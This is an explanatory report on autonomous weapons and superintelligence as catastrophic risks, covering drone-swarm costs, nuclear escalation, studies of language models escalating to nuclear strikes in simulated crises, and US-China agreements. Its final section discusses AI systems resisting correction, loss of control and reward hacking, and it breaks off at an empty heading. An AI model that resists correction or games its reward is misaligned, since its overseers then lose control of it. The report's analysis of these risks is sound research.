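# Autonomous Weapons and Superintelligence as Future Catastrophic Risks: What Anticipatory Governance Requires

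## What are autonomous weapons, superintelligence and anticipatory governance?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Participants in policy debates often group the two together as AI dangers whose worst forms are still to come. Anticipatory governance means preparing rules, monitoring and institutions before a technology causes harm or its use becomes entrenched.

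Autonomous weapons and superintelligence are less alike than pairing them implies. A weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the target, which takes so little intelligence that a landmine qualifies. Superintelligence is defined only by ability, and a superintelligent system might never be involved with weapons.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) but have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. This disagreement has helped to slow treaty talks. Most working definitions are nevertheless based on how tasks are divided between person and machine, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

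The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore chooses the description, and the match determines which particular object is hit. The process does not require AI. The ICRC's examples include mines, the close-in guns that defend warships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target to dive on. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

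The US Department of Defense sorts the same range into three classes. With a semi-autonomous weapon (a human "in the loop"), an operator selects the target or group of targets and the weapon then engages them, as many guided missiles do. An operator-supervised weapon (a human "on the loop") finds and engages targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service sets supervised weapons apart from LAWS, but the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. The broader definition seems better for thinking about risk, since a navy could stop supervising a ship's gun without changing the gun itself.

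On that reading, autonomous weapons are old and fairly common. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems that could engage targets without an operator's involvement. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radars, which are easy to identify by the signals they emit. Mines aside, militaries have mostly kept tight limits on how they use such weapons. According to the ICRC, they generally aim them at military objects like missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising who can intervene.

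The drones used in the war in Ukraine strain those habits, though most are less autonomous than their publicity suggests. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the standard AI feature, "last-mile targeting". The pilot clicks on an object in the video feed, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming has cut the radio link. One maker of the software reported that a brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. The figure is preliminary and comes from a supplier, but it explains the demand. Because a person still picks the target, this is lock-on, which the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said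 in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that his country had "partly implemented" fuller autonomy in some devices.

Russia may have gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run target recognition, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drone. Without a radio, nobody could have piloted it in flight, but somebody could have loaded a target before take-off. The case for full autonomy therefore depends on the drones' observed behaviour, which included selecting targets independently and flying in coordinated groups. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting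 by The New York Times, describes a strike on 6 July 2026 in which a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe the wreckage from this and other attacks proves that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Because they work for one side in the war, CSIS's "likely" still seems about right.

A weapon's hardware often isn't enough to determine whether it is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. In practice, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target. The same drone can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its orders.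 The article also describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, the Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the operator has selected those targets.

Decision-support software, unlike an autonomous weapon, leaves the decision to people. It sifts surveillance data and proposes targets or plans, and the ICRC treats it as a separate concern in its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*. The distinction matters legally because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires people to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that once AI selects and attacks targets by itself, it becomes harder to reconstruct who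 decided what, and on what basis. The distinction is harder to draw in practice. An officer who approves a list of machine-proposed targets in a few seconds has formally made the decision but may have exercised little judgment. And as militaries link sensors, planning software and weapons into one network, more of the autonomy may lie in the network, which a definition written for individual weapons would not cover.

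### Human-level AI and beyond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and add that it could bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances. A definition that mentions only ability works better for discussing risk, because much of the disagreement is about how much such a system would change.

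Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are related to superintelligence but are not part of its definition. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human help. Bostrom and colleagues think early superintelligent systems might do this fast enough to set off an "intelligence explosion". Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People could in principle keep control of a superintelligent system, or lose control of a far less capable one.

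Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The public frontier models of late 2026 outperform nearly all people in some fields, including mathematics and programming, and can work through long tasks as agents. They can fairly be called superhuman in some areas, but they are not superintelligent, because superintelligence requires a substantial lead at essentially everything and their abilities are still uneven. Whether they count as AGI is harder to say. Someone who averages performance across tasks might already say they do, while someone who requires human-level performance on each task would say they don't. Both would be applying different definitions to the same evidence, which is a reason not to rely much on the term.

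Autonomous weapons do not require frontier AI. According to CSIS, Russia isn't competing in frontier AI, and its developers instead adapt openly available foreign models and build narrow machine-learning functions into drones. A small drone that must work without a data link can use only its onboard computer, and one Ukrainian company sells vision modules for about $70. Rules aimed at giant data centres would not cover such weapons.

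### How many deaths make a global catastrophe?

A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of very large loss of life across several regions of the world, though researchers disagree about how large. In an early definition quoted by Maas and colleagues, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković said that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would, even if some region escaped unharmed. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths across at least several regions, within a period of minutes to several years.

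For many risks in this field, the choice of definition makes no practical difference. A disaster that kills hundreds of millions meets either threshold, as would the worst outcomes people fear from superintelligence, including human extinction. The choice does matter for weapons. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, respectively. Reaching one million deaths would take almost five times that combined toll, and reaching 10 million would take almost 47 times. The same attack by a swarm of armed drones could therefore be a borderline global catastrophe under the lower threshold and fall far short under the higher one.

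One million is the more useful figure, since a threshold of 10 million would exclude much of the mass killing that weapons policy exists to prevent. But if autonomous weapons killed two million people in a single country, the condition about several regions would still exclude those deaths. Applying the threshold also requires deciding whether to count only the deaths the weapons inflict or also those in a wider war they help to start. And a death count misses some kinds of harm. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) suggests that the more important danger of autonomous weapons may be finely targeted violence, or the threat of it, which could tighten authoritarian control while killing far fewer than a million people.

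### Acting before the harm

The case for governing a technology in advance usually starts from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be, but changing course is slow and expensive once the effects are clear, because industries, armies and habits by then depend on it. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose worst problem, according to a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time anyone understood what cars would do to cities and air, people had built much of modern life around them.

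The dilemma applies differently in the two cases. Simple autonomous weapons are well into the late stage, with factories and military units committed to them, while large coordinated swarms are nearer the beginning. Trager argues that preventing capabilities from spreading may be much easier than destroying them afterwards or stopping people from using what they already know. Software adds to the difficulty because anyone who has it can copy it. Superintelligence is still in the early stage, and the only evidence comes from theory and the behaviour of weaker systems. Waiting for better evidence, though normally sensible, is risky here because the first clear evidence could itself be a loss of control. People might then never reach the late stage, in which they would know the effects and could still correct them, though with difficulty.

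The usual alternative to anticipatory governance is to regulate after harm has occurred. This lets lawmakers see what went wrong and avoid wasting effort on dangers that never materialise. Landmines, the crudest autonomous weapons, became subject to special treaties only after armies had used them, with what the ICRC calls "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". People had already been maimed by the time the evidence was available. Waiting for such evidence is grim but tolerable when harms occur gradually and lawmakers can learn from each one, but it is a poor plan for a harm that might happen all at once.

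Anticipatory governance differs from the precautionary principle. The version of the principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Precaution supplies a default while there is doubt, whereas anticipatory governance tries to reduce the doubt and keep the means of acting on what is learned, and it may well let the technology proceed. For example, a ban on superintelligence until its developers can show it is safe would be precautionary, while a standing duty to test frontier models, with an authority that can halt development if the tests go badly, would be anticipatory. One could support both. Precaution alone gives uncertain guidance when delay could also cause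 serious harm. Bostrom and colleagues observe that superintelligence might bring life-saving technology, so people who care about surviving to see it may have reason to want it soon.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and preferred choices that stay easy to correct. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies related reasoning to AI as a whole, and treats governance as steering that has to begin before infrastructure and organisations have developed around early decisions. In practice, that could mean a legal trigger based on the computing power used in training or on what a system can do, a monitoring body set up before it is needed, or a rule with a fixed review date.

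Both subjects are still labelled "longer-term", but the label is outdated. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and declined to defend the assumption; leading AI companies now name it as a goal and spend accordingly. On 30 September, Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported the US defence secretary's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the deadlines for setting it up. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of them plausible within the next few years.

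## Could autonomous weapons cause a global catastrophe?

Autonomous weapons could lead to a million or more deaths in two ways. Someone could use enormous numbers of cheap drones to kill people directly, or automated systems could help turn a crisis into a war, possibly a nuclear one, that no leader intended. Escalation looks more dangerous than swarms because nuclear arsenals already exist and launching them takes only a decision. Drones have become much easier to mass-produce over the past few years, but a drone attack large enough to kill that many people would still be very hard to carry out.

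### What a million deaths would cost

Discussions of swarms usually start with an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The estimate is for "slaughterbots", very small drones that each find a person and set off an explosive charge. According to Maas and colleagues, Aguirre assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of those sent kill someone. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to cover delivery, for a total of $40 million, or $400 per death.

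As a formula:

cost = deaths × price per drone × 2 ÷ success rate

The cost grows in proportion to the number of deaths. Killing one million people, the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, would take two million drones and $400 million, about the price of four or five F-35 fighters.

The small attack drones that Ukrainian pilots steer through a video link have tended to cost closer to $500 than $100. Pilots aim many of their drones at vehicles and bunkers, so the Ukrainian brigade's hit rates, 20% without targeting software and 80% with it, don't measure how often drones kill people. The war's totals suggest a much lower kill rate. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to reach 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). If half of those 10 million drones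 each killed someone, a year's output would kill five million people, far more than the war has killed. If they killed 200,000 people a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the success rate would be 2%.

| Price per drone | Share of drones that kill | Drones needed for one million deaths | Cost, doubled for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 80% | 1.25 million | $1.25 billion |
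| $500 | 50% | 2 million | $2 billion |
| $500 | 20% | 5 million | $5 billion |
| $500 | 2% | 50 million | $50 billion |

The 2% figure probably understates what an attacker could do to a city. Many of Ukraine's drones are used to scout or to attack vehicles, and the people they attack are soldiers, who disperse, dig in and jam radio links. Civilians with no defences would be far easier to kill. But 50% seems high after the first few minutes, once people have gone indoors and shut the windows.

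The largest military powers could afford even $50 billion, so cost alone doesn't rule out a catastrophic swarm. Maas and colleagues cite the researcher Alexey Turchin's suggestion that drones might have to cost less than $1 each before fleets big enough for a global catastrophe became viable. That seems inconsistent with the arithmetic, unless he was thinking of many more than a million deaths.

Terrorists would have to buy or build millions of drones without anyone noticing, and Maas and colleagues doubt that any such group could. A smaller fleet could spread a chemical or biological agent, but the death toll would depend mostly on the agent. It could also attack nuclear power plants, shipping canals or other points where damage spreads widely. Armed groups have already hit oil pipelines and airports with drones in the Yemen conflict. Such attacks don't need autonomy, though, and it is unclear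 whether any could kill a million people.

### Does the case against near-term swarms still hold?

In 2023, Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They gave three main reasons: swarms offered no clear cost advantage over other weapons of mass killing, industry could not make enough of them, and states already had more destructive options.

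Events have since weakened the argument about production. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast covered an established market for military aircraft, not cheap quadcopters, so consumer drones are a fairer comparison. About five million of those were sold worldwide in 2020, and forecasters expected sales of 9.6 million in 2030. Maas and colleagues conceded that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become feasible if commercial supply chains all switched to autonomous weapons. Ukraine now claims to make twice as many drones a year as consumers worldwide bought in 2020.

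Zelensky's figure calls for some caution because it comes from a wartime president and covers drones of every type. Most of them also need a pilot. Removing that need might be fairly cheap. At $70 each, the vision modules that one Ukrainian company sells would add $140 million to the price of two million drones. But software that holds a drone on a target someone has already chosen does less than a slaughterbot, which would have to search a street, pick out a person and steer around obstacles on its own. Very small drones also have little room for batteries, computing hardware or explosives, which is why Maas and colleagues thought insect-sized ones would be of little use beyond reconnaissance.

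Getting the drones to their victims now looks like a bigger obstacle than making them. Small drones can fly only for minutes, so an attacker has to bring them close. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and launched them at Russian bomber bases far from the front. By Zelensky's account, the raid used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare. An attack with two million drones would be equivalent to about 17,000 such raids, and most of the drones would have to be launched before the target country reacted. Experiments with coordinated flight have also been small by comparison. In one American demonstration, aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones that made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation. A mass attack wouldn't strictly need such coordination, since thousands of drones could each search for targets independently, but many would then pursue the same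 people.

Battlefield use has been on an even smaller scale. A United Nations report in 2021 suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. In May of that year, the Israeli military used drone swarms in Gaza to locate, identify and strike targets. Russia has probably also let drones choose their own targets. It seems clear that scruples won't keep autonomous weapons out of war, but these cases are little evidence of whether anyone could use a million of them at once.

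Defences would push the cost up further. In Ukraine, soldiers jam drones, hang nets over roads, and bring drones down with guns or other drones. Jamming does little against a weapon that needs no radio link, but the other defences still work. A defence that stops nine drones out of ten would multiply the cost by ten, because the attacker would need ten times as many drones. For a $500 drone that would otherwise kill half the time, the total would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. However, few cities have anything like that protection, and the others would be slow to build it for an attack that had never happened.

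Maas and colleagues list estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Any of these could kill on the scale that Aguirre estimates would cost $40 million with drones. But these estimates exclude the billions a country must spend on a nuclear programme before its first warhead, so they understate the cost for any state without nuclear weapons. Drones also require no uranium, plutonium or toxins, whose supply governments monitor. Biological weapons may be cheaper than both drones and nuclear weapons. A 1969 United Nations study estimated the cost of causing civilian casualties at $1 per square kilometre with biological weapons, $600 with chemical, $800 with nuclear and $2,000 with conventional ones, though these figures are far too old to rely on.

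Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst quoted by Maas and colleagues, thinks drone swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but are unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that wanted to kill a million people could do it faster with its existing weapons than with a swarm. A state without nuclear weapons would risk retaliation from its victim or the victim's allies, whatever weapon it used.

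None of this protects people from their own government. A state that turned drones on its own population would have no border to cross, few defences to beat and no retaliation in kind to fear. It would also need fewer people willing to kill. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, largely with machetes and other simple weapons, but their leaders had to recruit or coerce huge numbers of people to take part. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and a regime could use autonomous weapons instead. Maas and colleagues name mass repression and genocide as cases that researchers have neglected. These could easily be the worst direct uses of autonomous weapons, even though killings confined to one country would not meet the usual definition of a global catastrophe.

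The other way drones could directly kill a million people is in a long conventional war between major powers. If each side made tens of millions of drones a year, deaths could reach that total within several years and across several regions. Autonomy would raise the toll, but the catastrophe would be the war itself, so it matters whether autonomous weapons make war more likely.

### Machines reacting to machines

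Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats and aircraft, all programmed to defend themselves. One side's drone develops a steering fault and turns sharply towards a rival boat. The boat's software classifies the turn as an attack and fires. Other drones detect the shot and return fire without human approval, because their designers expected missiles that leave only seconds to react. Each system treats the other's response as further evidence of an attack. Dozens of craft may have sunk by the time an officer on either side reads a report, even though every machine except the faulty drone may have followed its rules exactly.

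Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the main US share index down by about 9% within minutes, before it largely recovered. Exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most extreme prices, and they now pause trading when prices fall too quickly. Two hostile states have no authority above them that could pause a clash between their autonomous weapons, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

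Testing is of limited help because each side can test its machines only against guesses about the opponent's software, which the opponent keeps secret. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so competition pushes designers towards less predictable behaviour. A rule that made machines wait for a person would reduce the danger, but a side that followed it would lose exchanges against a side that didn't, so it would be hard to keep unilaterally.

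A clash between drones need not escalate, and leaders may even find restraint easier because nobody has died. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But leaders who expect to lose only machines may send them into places where they would never have risked a crew. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

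Autonomous weapons save lives if they replace soldiers who would have died, but even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh that benefit. If the weapons spare *N* soldiers, a nuclear war would kill *M* people, and the weapons raise the chance of such a war by Δ*p*, they save lives on balance only if *N* is greater than Δ*p* × *M*. For example, if they spare 100,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, raising the chance of nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point cancels the benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small, but the calculation shows why saving soldiers' lives is a good argument for the weapons in a limited war and a weaker one between nuclear powers. If the weapons made nuclear war less likely, the calculation would favour them.

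### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

Nuclear war meets any threshold for a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an American war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people. They also cite research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. In one scenario, 100 nuclear weapons would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by about 20% to 40% over the first five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists dispute these climate models, but the direct deaths from a large nuclear exchange would be enough for a global catastrophe even without famine.

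Much of the AI involved in this risk is decision-support software, including systems that watch for missiles, rather than autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues adapt a typology by the scholar James Johnson to sort the ways AI could contribute. A state might escalate on purpose because AI had led it to believe it could win by striking first. It might escalate inadvertently by acting on false information. In what Johnson calls catalytic escalation, a third party might provoke two nuclear powers into fighting, for example by interfering with one side's command systems. Or human and machine failures might combine to cause a launch that nobody had properly decided on.

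An early-warning system could cause a global catastrophe by falsely reporting a nuclear attack. Real attacks are so rare that most of the alarms from even a very good system will be false. Suppose a system wrongly reports an attack on one day in a thousand, and a real attack comes on one day in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years. Over ten thousand days, the system will raise ten false alarms and, at best, one true one. Someone therefore has to question the alarms, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983, when he correctly doubted a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles. AI might be better than the Soviet system at recognising a reflection or a faulty sensor, and it could give leaders more time to think. But its developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, and operators who have watched a system get thousands of routine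 cases right may stop questioning it.

Targeting software can also weaken deterrence. A country feels fairly safe from a first strike if it can hide some of its missiles on trucks or submarines and fire back. If its leaders come to believe that a rival's AI can find those launchers by combining satellite images and other data, they have reasons to disperse weapons early in a crisis, give junior commanders authority to fire, or launch before their missiles are destroyed. They have these reasons even if the AI can't find the launchers. Some specialists doubt that it could, because good training images of mobile launchers are scarce, but their doubts reduce the danger only if the governments that fear a strike share them.

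The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. The system kept a few human operators. Once switched on in a crisis, it was set up to launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Some American commentators have called for an AI version. Senior US defence officials have rejected the idea, and Maas and colleagues found little sign in 2023 that any state seriously wanted to hand over launch decisions.

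Failures could also begin in the systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electricity grids, communications networks and intelligence databases, many of which also serve conventional forces. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant for a conventional command network might look to its victim like an attempt to disable nuclear command before a first strike. The victim would have little time to find out who had done it or why. Maas and colleagues conclude that these connections with nuclear weapons have a much higher potential for global catastrophe than swarms do, and that still seems right after the rise in drone production.

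### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Commercial language models are entering military analysis and planning, so several researchers have tested how they behave in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the results that drew the most attention. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear superpowers against each other and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action had changed received notice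 of this.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. Full strategic nuclear war broke out three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to full strategic nuclear war.

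GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when the scenario set a deadline. In open-ended games it lost every time and seldom used nuclear weapons, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

The 95% figure is easy to misread. Payne's scenarios included cues that favoured escalation, such as telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The games had winners and losers, and the models did not face real voters, generals or deaths. Payne had no human players for comparison. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He also says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

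A much larger test produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised and how the problem was worded. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Actual use accounted for less than 2% for every model.

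Part of the gap between the two studies may arise because risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. This doesn't explain 95%, and decisions in a real crisis are not independent. Still, a low rate of nuclear use per answer may produce a high risk over a long crisis.

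Inconsistency may be the more practical problem for anyone who wants a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, nuclear options were chosen 31% of the time when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The format was narrow, since models picked from a fixed list in a single exchange, in English, and could not ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues, like Payne, had no human answers to compare with the models'.

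The language in which a model is prompted or told to reason can change how often it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a board game in which a nuclear-armed country faces an opponent that cannot retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the models launched in most runs in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning comfortably, launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. With the same English prompt and an added instruction to do all its reasoning in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when the instruction specified Japanese. Each condition had only 30 runs, and because the game was rigged in favour of launching, the absolute rates are nearly meaningless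 as forecasts.

These experiments give a good reason to distrust any single test that seems to show a model is safe to consult in a crisis, because a deadline, a different country or another language can change the advice. An official who sees one confident recommendation couldn't tell that the next run might have produced the opposite advice. The experiments don't show that an AI would start a nuclear war.

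### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. China had never made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither government had feared that AI was about to be given control of nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He described the agreement as a good place for the two leading AI powers to start.

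According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made similar statements, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions. The Lima statement is a political commitment, however, and includes no way to verify that either side keeps it. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who made that decision would comply even if AI had identified the attack, ranked the targets and drafted the options. Many of the dangers described above would arise in those earlier steps.

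Donald Trump and Xi have since added to it, at least according to the US. After their summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering "major" military decisions, which would be much narrower, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

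The Shenzhen understanding reaches beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weak word, since a person who switches on an autonomous weapon and walks away has been involved. If the two governments meant that someone must approve each attack, they would have to give up weapons that both sides' planners want, and nothing suggests that they intend to. The crisis channel is a smaller commitment but may do more good. In the strait with the two navies, it would not stop the first exchange of fire, which would be over in seconds. But before deciding how to respond, the two governments could use it to tell each other that a steering fault had started the exchange.

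## Why is superintelligence treated as a catastrophic risk?

Superintelligence could kill people on a vast scale even if nobody connected it to a weapon. The main fear is that developers will build a system far more capable than themselves, fail to give it the goals they intended, and find out too late that they can't correct it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI may come to exceed people at most cognitive tasks.
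2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
3. A capable enough system with the wrong goals could resist correction, since correction would stop it from achieving them.
4. The result could be irreversible, through human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

People who expect little time to react to superintelligence usually cite recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence could be a catastrophic risk even without it, because a system that took decades to build could still escape control.

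People who find every premise plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion. Giving each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, yields 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while giving each 50% yields about 6%. This may partly explain why individual estimates range from effectively zero to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the estimates are also hard to compare because many experts don't specify a period and "doom" can mean either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

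### AI that builds better AI

The first premise has become much easier to accept. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That spring, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. By December, leading models often finished tasks of that length, though perhaps not 80% of the time.

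AI research involves choosing experiments and waiting for scarce chips to run them, as well as writing code. How fast AI could improve itself depends on whether each gain makes the next one quicker. Suppose AI systems take over the research and need 12 months to double their research ability. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, five doublings take about 23 months, and the last three take just over five months. If every later doubling takes 50% longer, five doublings take about 13 years. Governments might cope with the slower pace, but at the faster one, developers could replace a generation of systems several times before a legislature finished debating it.

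The philosopher David Thorstad defends something closer to the slow version in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that a bottleneck in any one part of the process holds up the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes an intelligence explosion seriously but lists his paper among what might be the strongest arguments against it. His objections make endless acceleration unlikely, but they give less reason to rule out a burst of a year or two, which might be enough to take AI well past human ability before the bottlenecks mattered.

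Many people in the industry think such a burst is possible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated research could speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

### Why training can produce the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it. They give the system tasks, score the results, and adjust its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is only a proxy for what they want. If the system finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that behaviour too. In a well-known early case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle repeatedly, collecting the same bonus targets, and never finished.

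A flawed goal does little harm in a boat race, but the fear is that a much more capable system could pursue one effectively in the real world. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from games and staged experiments.

### The Hugging Face incident

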